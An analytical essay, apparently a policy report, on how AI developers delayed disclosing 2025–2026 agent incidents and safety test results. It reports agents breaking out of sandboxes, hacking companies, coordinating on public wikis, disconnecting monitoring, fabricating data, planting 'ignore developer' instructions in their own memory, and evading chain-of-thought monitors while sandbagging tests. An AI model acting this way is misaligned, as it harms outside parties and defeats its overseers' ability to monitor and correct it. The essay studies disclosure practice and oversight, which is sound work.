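A company that waits risks having someone else reveal the finding first, and the risk grows as more people know. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of talking to a reporter in any month. If five people know, the chance that at least one has talked after three months is 14%. If 50 people know, it is 39% after one month and 78% after three.

In the cyberattack study by Amir and colleagues, share prices fell about five times as much on average when outsiders revealed an attack as when the company disclosed it. If the same ratio applied here, a company would gain by waiting only while the chance of exposure stayed below about 20%. The company with five insiders would wait three months, and the company with 50 would publish immediately. The true threshold may be higher, because the withheld attacks were also more damaging, which may explain part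 of the larger fall.

Staff at the leading developers do speak to outsiders. Reuters relied partly on insiders for its account of the wiki incident, and some of them said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. In the same week as Altman's interview, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of acting irresponsibly. OpenAI now lets employees appeal to senior leadership if colleagues reject their request to disclose something. This may reduce leaks, but the company still makes the final decision.

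Affected organisations can also disclose an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent millions of requests to its servers. According to Januschewsky's *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (2026), OpenAI apparently learned of this from outside. If so, the prospect of exposure could not have made OpenAI disclose the activity sooner, because it did not yet know about it.

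Customers need warnings about faults that could harm them, and these warnings may also protect the developer. Users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and whole databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, notes that OpenAI had already warned of potential risks. The warning did not prevent the losses, but it makes the company harder to accuse of hiding the danger.

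A reputation for candour is the hardest benefit to measure. Before the Opus 4 launch, an Anthropic product manager told Goldman that sharing safety standards puts pressure on other developers to improve, which he called a "race to the top". *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the six cases OpenAI published in September 2026 all involved unreleased models or training runs. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them, so fear of exposure does not fully explain why OpenAI published them. But OpenAI had promised its reporting scheme the day after the Reuters story, when it had an unusually strong reason to repair its reputation.

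### Delays that protect other people

An early announcement can be wrong. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy agent activity caused an outage on an internal software server. Its staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. The incident's leaders did not yet realise that the agents had been using the server as a message board, although another team had seen signs of this in late May. An announcement that week would probably have described a server fault and missed the more serious problem.

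Early publication can also expose other users of the same software to attack. The agents gained administrator access through a flaw in the server software, and OpenAI privately told the software's maker, JFrog. Details of an escape could help other AI models as well as human attackers. Once online, some of OpenAI's agents read the paper and code behind the test they were taking to work out how it was graded. A later model could probably learn from a published escape method in the same way.

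OpenAI still announced its part in the breach on 21 July and published the full technical report 36 days later. The event that ends a delay often suggests the reason for it. A delay for repairs should end at about the time the repairs do, and a delay to protect a share sale should end after the sale closes. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident the day after the Reuters story, more than two months after the agents had stopped editing. An unfinished repair is therefore unlikely to explain the delay, though an unfinished investigation could.

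### Which motives fit the disclosure models

| Motive | Closest model | Fit and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share sale or listing | Managers who care mostly about the current price | Good fit, but the link to actual delays is conjecture |
| Lawsuits and criticism | Costly disclosure | Good fit, with some evidence of both costs |
| Classification as research | Doubt about what the company knows | Partial fit, supported by OpenAI's own explanation |
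| Leaks and third parties | Absorbed bad news | Fits the idea that concealment gets harder over time |
| A competitor's launch | Clustering after outside news | Conjecture |
| Pending legislation | Costly disclosure | Conjecture, and the motive could also favour publishing |
| Reputation and customer warnings | None | The models leave out both |

Dye's model only partly fits the practice of classifying safety findings as research. As in the model, outsiders who don't know that a finding exists cannot hold the company's silence against it. But Dye's manager recognises the news and chooses to withhold it, whereas a research label can keep a finding from reaching a manager as something to disclose.

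Verrecchia's model fits legal costs better, provided those costs rise with the severity of the finding. But the most serious incidents are also more likely to have victims who can reveal them, so a company has the most reason to wait when a serious failure stayed on its own network and only a few employees know about it.

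## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026: when they happened, were found and were published

Between 21 July and 9 October 2026, the public learned of about ten incidents or groups of incidents involving the leading developers' models, some of which had begun months or a year earlier. The hoarding hypothesis predicts a burst like this, but one would also occur if a single company's disclosure prompted others to search for incidents for the first time. The detection dates help to distinguish these explanations.

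In the table, the event date is the date of the earliest known action, and the publication date is the first day the public could read about the case. Dates are in 2026 unless another year appears. A dash means that no separate notice or prompt is known.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice | Publication | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | What prompted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8 days | 2 days | Hugging Face's announcement and an internal alert |
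| OpenAI: agents' internal message board | 12 May | About 26 May | – | 5 August | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks | The Hugging Face investigation |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 24 May | About 22 June, or some weeks before publication | European Commission, date undisclosed | 4 September | 4 weeks or more | A few weeks to 11 weeks | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI: earliest of six incidents | October 2025 | Possibly mid-March or later | – | 16 September | Possibly 4 months or more | Possibly up to 6 months | New reporting scheme |
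| Anthropic: three breaches | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks | 6 days | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic: fourth breach | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks | Gathering files for METR |
| Anthropic: biological safeguards off | May 2025 | Probably by April | – | 14 August | Up to 11 months | Probably 15 weeks or more | – |
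| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October | About 10 weeks | About 2 weeks | Anthropic's own detection |
| UK AI Security Institute: test of an Anthropic model | July | By 4 August | – | 4 August | Under 5 weeks | Under 5 weeks | The institute's decision |

### The Hugging Face breach and the warnings before it

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity by their own models. On 20 July, they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and told the public on 21 July.

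A disclosure lag of two days is short, but it's weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves when it has a choice. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have identified the company soon anyway.

OpenAI took longer to disclose what its staff had seen before the breach. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal software server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the test, saying it was unnecessary. OpenAI cleaned up the server after the outage of early July and restarted the tests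 on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The internal team had noticed it about ten weeks earlier.

OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This is plausible, since knowledge of the ignition switch was similarly scattered across General Motors. But the alert of 27 June makes their ignorance harder to excuse, because by then security responders as well as a research team had identified the message board. If OpenAI's account is right, its failure to share the information widely enough inside the company was serious, but it wasn't hoarding unless somebody who understood the finding chose to keep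 it from the public. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The outside reviewers could not test this account. METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and they looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process were out of scope.

There may also have been more warnings than OpenAI has described. In a letter of 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) quoted press reports that an agent had left notes on OpenAI's systems about escaping its constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. By 2 September, no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied the reports about monitoring, as Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Altman.

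### The German wiki

The wiki incident is the clearest case of a company knowing about a finding and not publishing it. OpenAI had apparently given agents a set of difficult research questions and let them read the web but not write on it. The agents found ways to write on public sites anyway and shared answers there.

In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew up a timeline from the researchers' report. It lists test edits on another wiki on 11 May and the first posts on DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers, on 24 May. A moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and started cleaning it up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Their activity stopped on 22 June and resumed only briefly, on 1 and 2 July.

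Counts of the posts differ:

| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| Reuters | More than 15,000 edits |
| SiliconANGLE | Roughly 17,000 posts |
| Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) | 18,000 messages |
| Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) | Nearly 20,000 messages |

The spread in the figures doesn't change the lags, and part of it may come from what each source counted. Edits aren't the same as messages, and the senator's figure refers to more than one public website.

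The detection date matters much more, and it is uncertain. The researchers, known as the Nightingale collective, found that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. Nolan reports that they took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had discovered the activity and shut it down. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI knew by about 22 June, so the company knew for 74 of the 103 days between the first post on DseWiki and the Reuters story. A training run can also end for other reasons, but the visits make a coincidence less likely.

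Reuters' two sources said only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". If that meant the middle of August, the disclosure lag would be about three weeks. Both versions could be true if engineers noticed the incident in June and senior people heard about it later. OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it had learned of the incident.

OpenAI could have disclosed the incident a few days before the story appeared, when it replied to Casar's question about how often its models had obtained unauthorised internet access. A footnote in the reply, dated 31 August, acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but Casar wrote that the company declined to describe or count them. A charitable reading is that OpenAI may have been thinking of the message board, which it had described publicly five days earlier. The wiki agents also had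 permission to read the web, so their case did not fit the question exactly. But if officials already knew about the wiki, the question directly invited them to mention it, and they didn't.

The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident, but did not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had informed a government but not the public or the site's owners. In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, published on 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported that Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. He said DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

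Some accounts, based on anonymous sources, also accuse OpenAI of enforcing silence. Nolan reports that employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters gave a slightly different account on 4 September, saying that officials kept the incident secret and that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false," and added that it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. Willison calls the denial "quite narrow". It doesn't address what executives may have said about publishing.

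Willison doubts that a cover-up would make sense, because the evidence was on public websites. This is a good reason to think that OpenAI did not plan to hide the incident forever. However, the evidence had been online for more than two months before anyone outside OpenAI connected it to the company, and the researchers found it in late August only because they were searching the internet for stray agents. A manager could reasonably have hoped that nobody would look at a dormant German wiki.

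OpenAI says it treated the case as misalignment research, which wouldn't require a cover-up either. But that explanation gives a reason for keeping the finding private, without any denial that the company did so. So "known and withheld" seems a fair description whichever motive was decisive, at least for the last few weeks before publication.

The activity also extended beyond the wiki. Six sets of investigators told Reuters or posted online that the agents had used other sites, and all those Reuters spoke to said there were more than ten. OpenAI did not say why it had kept quiet about this activity. It said that a broader review, still under way, had found nothing else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face breach. By that standard, smaller or less serious incidents could go unmentioned.

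### Six incidents on one day

Fried and Sabin describe six more reports, which OpenAI published on 16 September together with its voluntary reporting scheme. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Another model looked for other people's exposed credentials and then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. An unreleased model added instructions to ignore its developer to summaries meant for its own later use, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In two other reports, models put files on public hosting services. The sixth report concerned messages between agents on the internal server, a kind of activity OpenAI had already described in August.

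The dates don't quite match. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour "in the last six months", which would mean since mid-March, but Fried and Sabin date the two earliest uploads to October and January. One account may be imprecise. Both could also be right if OpenAI first noticed the October upload in mid-March or later. It would then have taken at least four and a half months to detect that upload and at most six more to disclose it.

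Of all the releases, this one looks most like a backlog, because OpenAI published six findings of different ages on the same day, eleven days after it had promised a framework in response to the wiki story. This resembles what the hoarding company did in the ten-month example, but comparing the two requires knowing when OpenAI detected each case. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked the controls to catch such incidents and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. If so, OpenAI may have discovered some of the six only shortly before publishing them.

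Other evidence suggests that OpenAI did not have a general policy of silence. In its earlier post on long-horizon models, OpenAI volunteered that incidents during internal use had led it to pause a model and rebuild its safety system. Outsiders were unlikely to discover those incidents. But the post also let OpenAI present the repairs along with the faults, which is easier than admitting to an unresolved problem on somebody else's website.

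### Anthropic's breaches

Anthropic found its first three breaches late but published them quickly. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day after finding transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents on 24 July. On 27 July it notified its testing partner, Irregular, and tried to reach the three affected organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published the incidents on 30 July.

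The earliest breach happened in April, so the public did not know about it for 91 to 120 days. The disclosure lag made up six of those days, or at most 7%. Even if Anthropic had no good reason for that lag, withholding the finding could explain very little of the delay.

This does not excuse the other 85 to 114 days. The search turned up suspicious transcripts on its first day, so it was evidently not very hard to do, and Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It isn't clear whether anyone had suggested such a check before July. Without evidence that someone had, the case looks like neglect rather than a deliberate decision not to check.

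Publishing within a week also had a drawback, because the first explanation was wrong in an important respect. In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September, it withdrew that explanation and said it now thought the models had interpreted evidence selectively in favour of continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. It blamed the weaker first analysis partly on its wish to disclose quickly.

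I think this case supports early disclosure more than it undermines it, provided the company keeps investigating and corrects its mistakes. The affected organisations needed to know about the intrusions whatever had caused them. It is more worrying that the early, mistaken explanation was also more flattering to the company than the corrected one. A company's first account of a cause probably deserves more suspicion than its first account of the dates.

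After finding the January breach, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known breaches again, which is some reassurance that it worked, although known kinds of incident are easier to recognise than new ones.

### Missing safeguards, a police tip and visa applications

On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological safeguards had been off on contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. April is the most likely detection date, because someone usually has to notice a missing safeguard to restore it. In that case, the disclosure lag was 15 to 19 weeks, far longer than for the breaches. If a routine update restored the safeguards and Anthropic discovered the gap only later, the lag was shorter. Checking whether anyone had exploited the gap would have taken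 time, but probably not four months.

As with the breaches, Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect the false police tip and about two more to publish it. The model sent the tip three days before OpenAI's July disclosure, and Anthropic found it in late September, so it can't have been part of any backlog of unpublished incidents the company had in July. Anthropic also disclosed a case involving visa applications in October.

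### An outside tester, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 differs from the other cases because a government body held the evidence. Anthropic therefore could not have delayed the news by waiting until its own assessment was ready. The institute ran the test in July and disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. In October it published a fuller analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic published its assessment 80 days after the institute's first report.

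Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, after a testing partner's error left the model with internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular, which had also built the evaluations involved in Anthropic's four breaches. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, notes that Meta disclosed the breach one day after launching its first coding agent. The timing is consistent with holding the news until after the launch, but Anthropic's announcement six days before the disclosure may also have prompted Meta or Irregular to look for breaches.

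In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during another of Irregular's tests, stopping each time after identifying the target as a real company, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026). Google confirmed the breaches by about the start of October, up to five months after they happened. How much of that time counts as disclosure lag depends on when Google learned of the breaches.

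The same news report lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the other developers with similar incidents involving Irregular. xAI's absence from the list is poor evidence that its models behaved better, because the company may not have used Irregular, or nobody may have searched its logs.

### Which findings companies knew about

| Case | Did the company know before 21 July? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
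| Anthropic's four breaches | No, by its own account | Undetected |
| False police tip | No, by Anthropic's account | Undetected |
| Hugging Face breach | Only from 19 July | Undetected at first, then published quickly |
| OpenAI's internal message board | Some staff did | Known to some staff, but apparently not understood by those in charge |
| German wiki | Probably | Known and withheld, for at least some weeks |
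| OpenAI's six incidents | Unclear | Unclear, but resembles a backlog |
| Biological safeguards | Probably | Unclear, with a possibly long disclosure lag |
| Meta and Google breaches | Unclear | Unclear |

Most of the entries under "undetected" depend on the companies' own dates. Anthropic had a reason to say that it discovered the breaches in July, because an earlier date would have meant admitting that it had delayed disclosing them. But its account has some support, because Anthropic named specific days, involved Irregular and promised METR access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. With that many potential witnesses, a false date would be risky.

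The wiki case is the only one where it is reasonably clear that the company knew about the incident and stayed silent. Even so, the evidence does not show whether OpenAI hid it to protect itself or didn't think of it as something to announce. In the message board case, it would help to know what the team that noticed the board in May told its managers. If the team warned them and got no response, the case would be much closer to hoarding.

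### Hoarding or newly prompted searching

The disclosures of late July and early August seem to have resulted mostly from new searches. The events were spread out between January and July, but Anthropic detected three breaches three days after OpenAI's announcement and the fourth in August. If it had been withholding earlier findings, its detection dates would be spread over the months before the announcement.

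Irregular's role also helps explain the bunching, because several developers had incidents in tests connected with the company. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, which gave it a reason to check its work for other clients. Meta's disclosure followed nine days later. There's no direct evidence that such a check led to Meta's disclosure, but a shared supplier can produce a cluster of disclosures even if no company held back news.

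OpenAI's disclosures in September fit hoarding better. The company had known about the wiki for at least several weeks but confirmed the incident only after a news story, and it then released six more findings at once. The clustering model of Acharya and colleagues does not fit especially well. In that model, companies publish soon after bad outside news because the news makes silence less attractive. If OpenAI's staff knew about the wiki by June, the company stayed silent for more than six weeks after the Hugging Face news. Reuters' sources said that executives were dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face during the silence, so the earlier bad news may have delayed disclosure.

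New searches also brought withheld findings to light. The Nightingale researchers went looking for stray agents because of the Hugging Face breach, and they found the wiki. OpenAI confirmed it in response to the Reuters story, and the pressure that followed probably hastened the release of the other six cases. So one disclosure led Anthropic to find things it had not known about and outsiders to find something OpenAI had known about and not published. Counting announcements after 21 July cannot separate the effect of new searching from that of earlier withholding.

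None of the cases closely matches the full mechanism of Jin and Myers, in which managers absorb bad news until the cost becomes too high and then give up. OpenAI's September release comes closest, but a news report forced the disclosure of the wiki incident, and there is no sign that the backlog had reached a limit.

### Incidents missing from the record

These conclusions come only from incidents that somebody eventually disclosed, so they may make companies look more candid than they are. A finding that a company is still withholding has no publication date, so the average disclosure lag excludes it.

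Most of the incidents in the table happened in 2026, so the longest delays for that year could not have shown up yet. Suppose developers detect ten incidents a month, and publish five of them after one month and the other five after a year. Someone who tracks incidents detected from January onward will have seen 25 publications by the end of June, all with a lag of one month, although the true average is six and a half months. The slow cases would start to appear only the following January, and the observer might then wrongly conclude that developers had suddenly become less open.

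Incidents that leave evidence outside the company are also more likely to become publicly known. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, and anyone could read the German wiki. When an agent misbehaves on an internal network, only its developer can see the evidence. The wiki case may therefore be the clearest example of withholding partly because it was the easiest to expose.

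Even public traces of AI agents are easy to miss. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Much of the activity was unconfirmed, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company.

Overlap between searches gives a rough way to estimate what they have all missed. If two people search independently and find n₁ and n₂ sites, with m in common, the total number of sites is about

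N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Two of the tallies Satter and Seetharaman report were 18 and 23 sites. If the lists had 12 sites in common, an illustrative number, the estimated total would be about 35. Many investigators started from the same clues on the German wiki, so their searches weren't independent. They would tend to find the same easy-to-find sites, which would make the estimate too low. Any sites they wrongly attributed to the agents would make it too high.

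The record is also a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic has more entries than Meta or Google, but it scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A company that never searched would have no entries. A fair comparison would require knowing how much each company had searched and how many incidents it had detected but not published. Casar asked OpenAI how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. By his account, OpenAI did not answer the question in its reply of 31 August.

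## Late, missing and selective reports of AI safety evaluations

Test results are even easier to withhold than incidents, because a test that a developer runs on its own computers usually leaves no trace anywhere else. The main check on this is the custom of publishing a system card with each new model, but how much a card reveals depends on the developer's choices.

### How a test result reaches a system card

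A developer first decides which dangers to test for, usually by following its own safety framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but not in automated AI research.

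The developer then chooses which version of the model to test. During training it saves many versions, called checkpoints, and an early one may behave differently from the one customers get. SpaceXAI (xAI's current business name) states in the Grok 4.6 model card that its results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it notes otherwise.

OpenAI's "pro" products spend more computing power on each question. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI treated results for the ordinary setting as a good guide to the pro setting and did not rerun most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, where the model was already near a risk threshold and extra computing power might improve its performance.

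Staff also decide which results to include, and a developer can mislead readers through that choice without publishing a false number. Suppose Larch tests five nearly identical versions of a model on 100 dangerous requests each, and each version's true refusal rate is 90%. Chance alone moves each score by about 3 percentage points, so the best of the five will average about 93.5%. If Larch publishes only that score, it reports a real test result but overstates the true refusal rate by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

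Readers can rarely check these choices. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi compared documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He argues that when companies don't connect a measurement to a safety claim, readers get a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace how it reached its decision.

A card can also change after publication. OpenAI corrected health-test scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days after release because it had configured the tests wrongly, and it listed the corrections in the card's change log. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of its cards, gives only one "published or updated" date for each. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, ten weeks after its first card came out, so readers can't work out the original delay from the list.

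### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the first model card, six pages long, on 16 April and a longer report in late June.

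If the spokesperson was right, Google already had results on release day, so the whole delay was disclosure lag rather than detection lag. It lasted at least three weeks for the short card and about three months for the fuller report.

Google had promised more than this at the White House in July 2023, when it pledged to publish safety evaluations for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers. It had not answered when Fortune asked in April whether the institute had tested the model.

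The dispute was partly about what counted as a "release". Google called the March version a preview and planned to publish a detailed technical report only after the Gemini 2.5 series became generally available. The lawmakers wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Their definition makes more sense for safety, because a dangerous ability poses as much risk in a preview as in a full release.

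Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised separate reports on dangerous-capability tests at regular intervals, with one "coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it removed the promise from the opening paragraph. Google may have changed its plans or only shortened the text.

The dates show a delay but not the reason for it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed competitive pressure to release models quickly, which would explain a late report whether the results were good or bad.

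### OpenAI, xAI and the record since

OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after launch in early 2025. It then published none for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. In March 2026, it released GPT-5.4 Pro with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The two probably share an underlying model, so the omission is smaller than it looks, but readers still could not tell how much more capable the Pro version was at dangerous tasks.

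xAI's record is worse. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and, according to Fortune (2025), claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. It published a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that Grok 4.5 launched on 9 July without one, but the article appears to be machine-written and is weak evidence on its own. The company has since published a card for Grok 4.5. In it, SpaceXAI describes the card's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, to show where it is most useful.

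Google's reporting has improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out in the month of the model's release and gave more information than earlier cards, and the separate report on dangerous capabilities appeared the same month. Google's list of model cards also includes one for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026. OpenAI published the Astra card on release day, and Anthropic says it publishes a card with every model. By late 2026, the three leading developers generally published cards at launch, while xAI did so inconsistently.

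Disclosure at launch can still come long after a model is first used, because developers often use their models internally first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A model that never goes on sale may not get a card.

### Late, omitted or never run

| What happened | What the developer has at launch | What readers see | Evidence that could reveal it |
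|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | A result | Nothing at first, then the result | The dates of the test and the report |
| Omitted test | A result | A card without the test | A full list of tests, an outside tester or a member of staff |
| Test never run | No result | A card without the test | The same |

Readers can tell that a report was late once it is published, but when a model card includes no biology test, they cannot tell whether the developer got an alarming result or never tested for one. While Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card, the AI policy newsletter Transformer pointed out that outsiders did not know whether Google had run any safety evaluations. Google addressed this in a statement to Fortune, but readers had to take the company's word for it. xAI claimed to have run tests on Grok 4, without saying which ones or how they had turned out.

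Dye's model depends on this doubt, which lets a developer with an alarming result pass for one that never tested. The difference matters because a developer that skipped the test has no result to withhold, even if it skipped the test to avoid a bad one.

### What the AI Safety Index measured

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine completed. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted their grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them for each domain, and then averaged the domains.

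| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and did not return the survey for the first time. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing, including the lack of data on automated AI research.

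The information-sharing grade is a poor guide to whether a company delays bad news. Its ten indicators include signing voluntary codes, endorsing a statement on superintelligence and completing the institute's own survey. One covers the reporting of serious incidents, but none measures how many days pass between a test and the publication of its results. The evidence used for the grade also ends on 3 June 2026, before nearly all of that summer's disclosures, so OpenAI's handling of the German wiki could not have affected its grade.

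The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and cannot verify companies' claims. For example, it found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with an AI model's help. If a company had run one and kept the result private, the institute's index would look the same.

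The institute mentions two other indices that measure different things: SaferAI's ratings of companies' safety frameworks, updated in July 2026, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, of which it cites the October 2023 and May 2024 editions. A high rating for a framework is evidence about what a company has promised to do, not about how promptly it reports the results.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

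Developers do publish unfavourable results. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. On 3 September 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that this monitoring had become harder.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text.

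This is a serious admission about a new flagship product, since OpenAI relies on such monitoring to catch misbehaviour. The company had also warned before release that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it slowed the launch for that reason. Both disclosures are evidence that OpenAI does not hide every bad result.

The presentation was still somewhat favourable. The overview listed the finding fifth of seven points and described monitorability as having "decreased". The full card described the decrease as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

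The finding also makes one of the better results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the flags came partly from monitors that read the chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures did not establish reliability and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

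Dye's model is one way to explain OpenAI's candour. The company had made chain-of-thought monitoring a core research goal, so outsiders would expect it to test each new model and would find silence suspicious. Nobody, however, expected a report on AI agents filling a dormant German wiki. OpenAI published the Astra finding one day before Reuters revealed the wiki incident, so its disclosure of a test result was poor evidence that it would also disclose incidents.

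### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's regular risk reports cover some models that it uses only internally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each report to be complete up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. Since reports can be six months apart, a finding made just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But as with General Motors' recalls, the clock starts only when the company makes that determination.

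The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. They may redact passages for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the full version. Redacting a finding is therefore harder to hide than leaving it out of an ordinary card.

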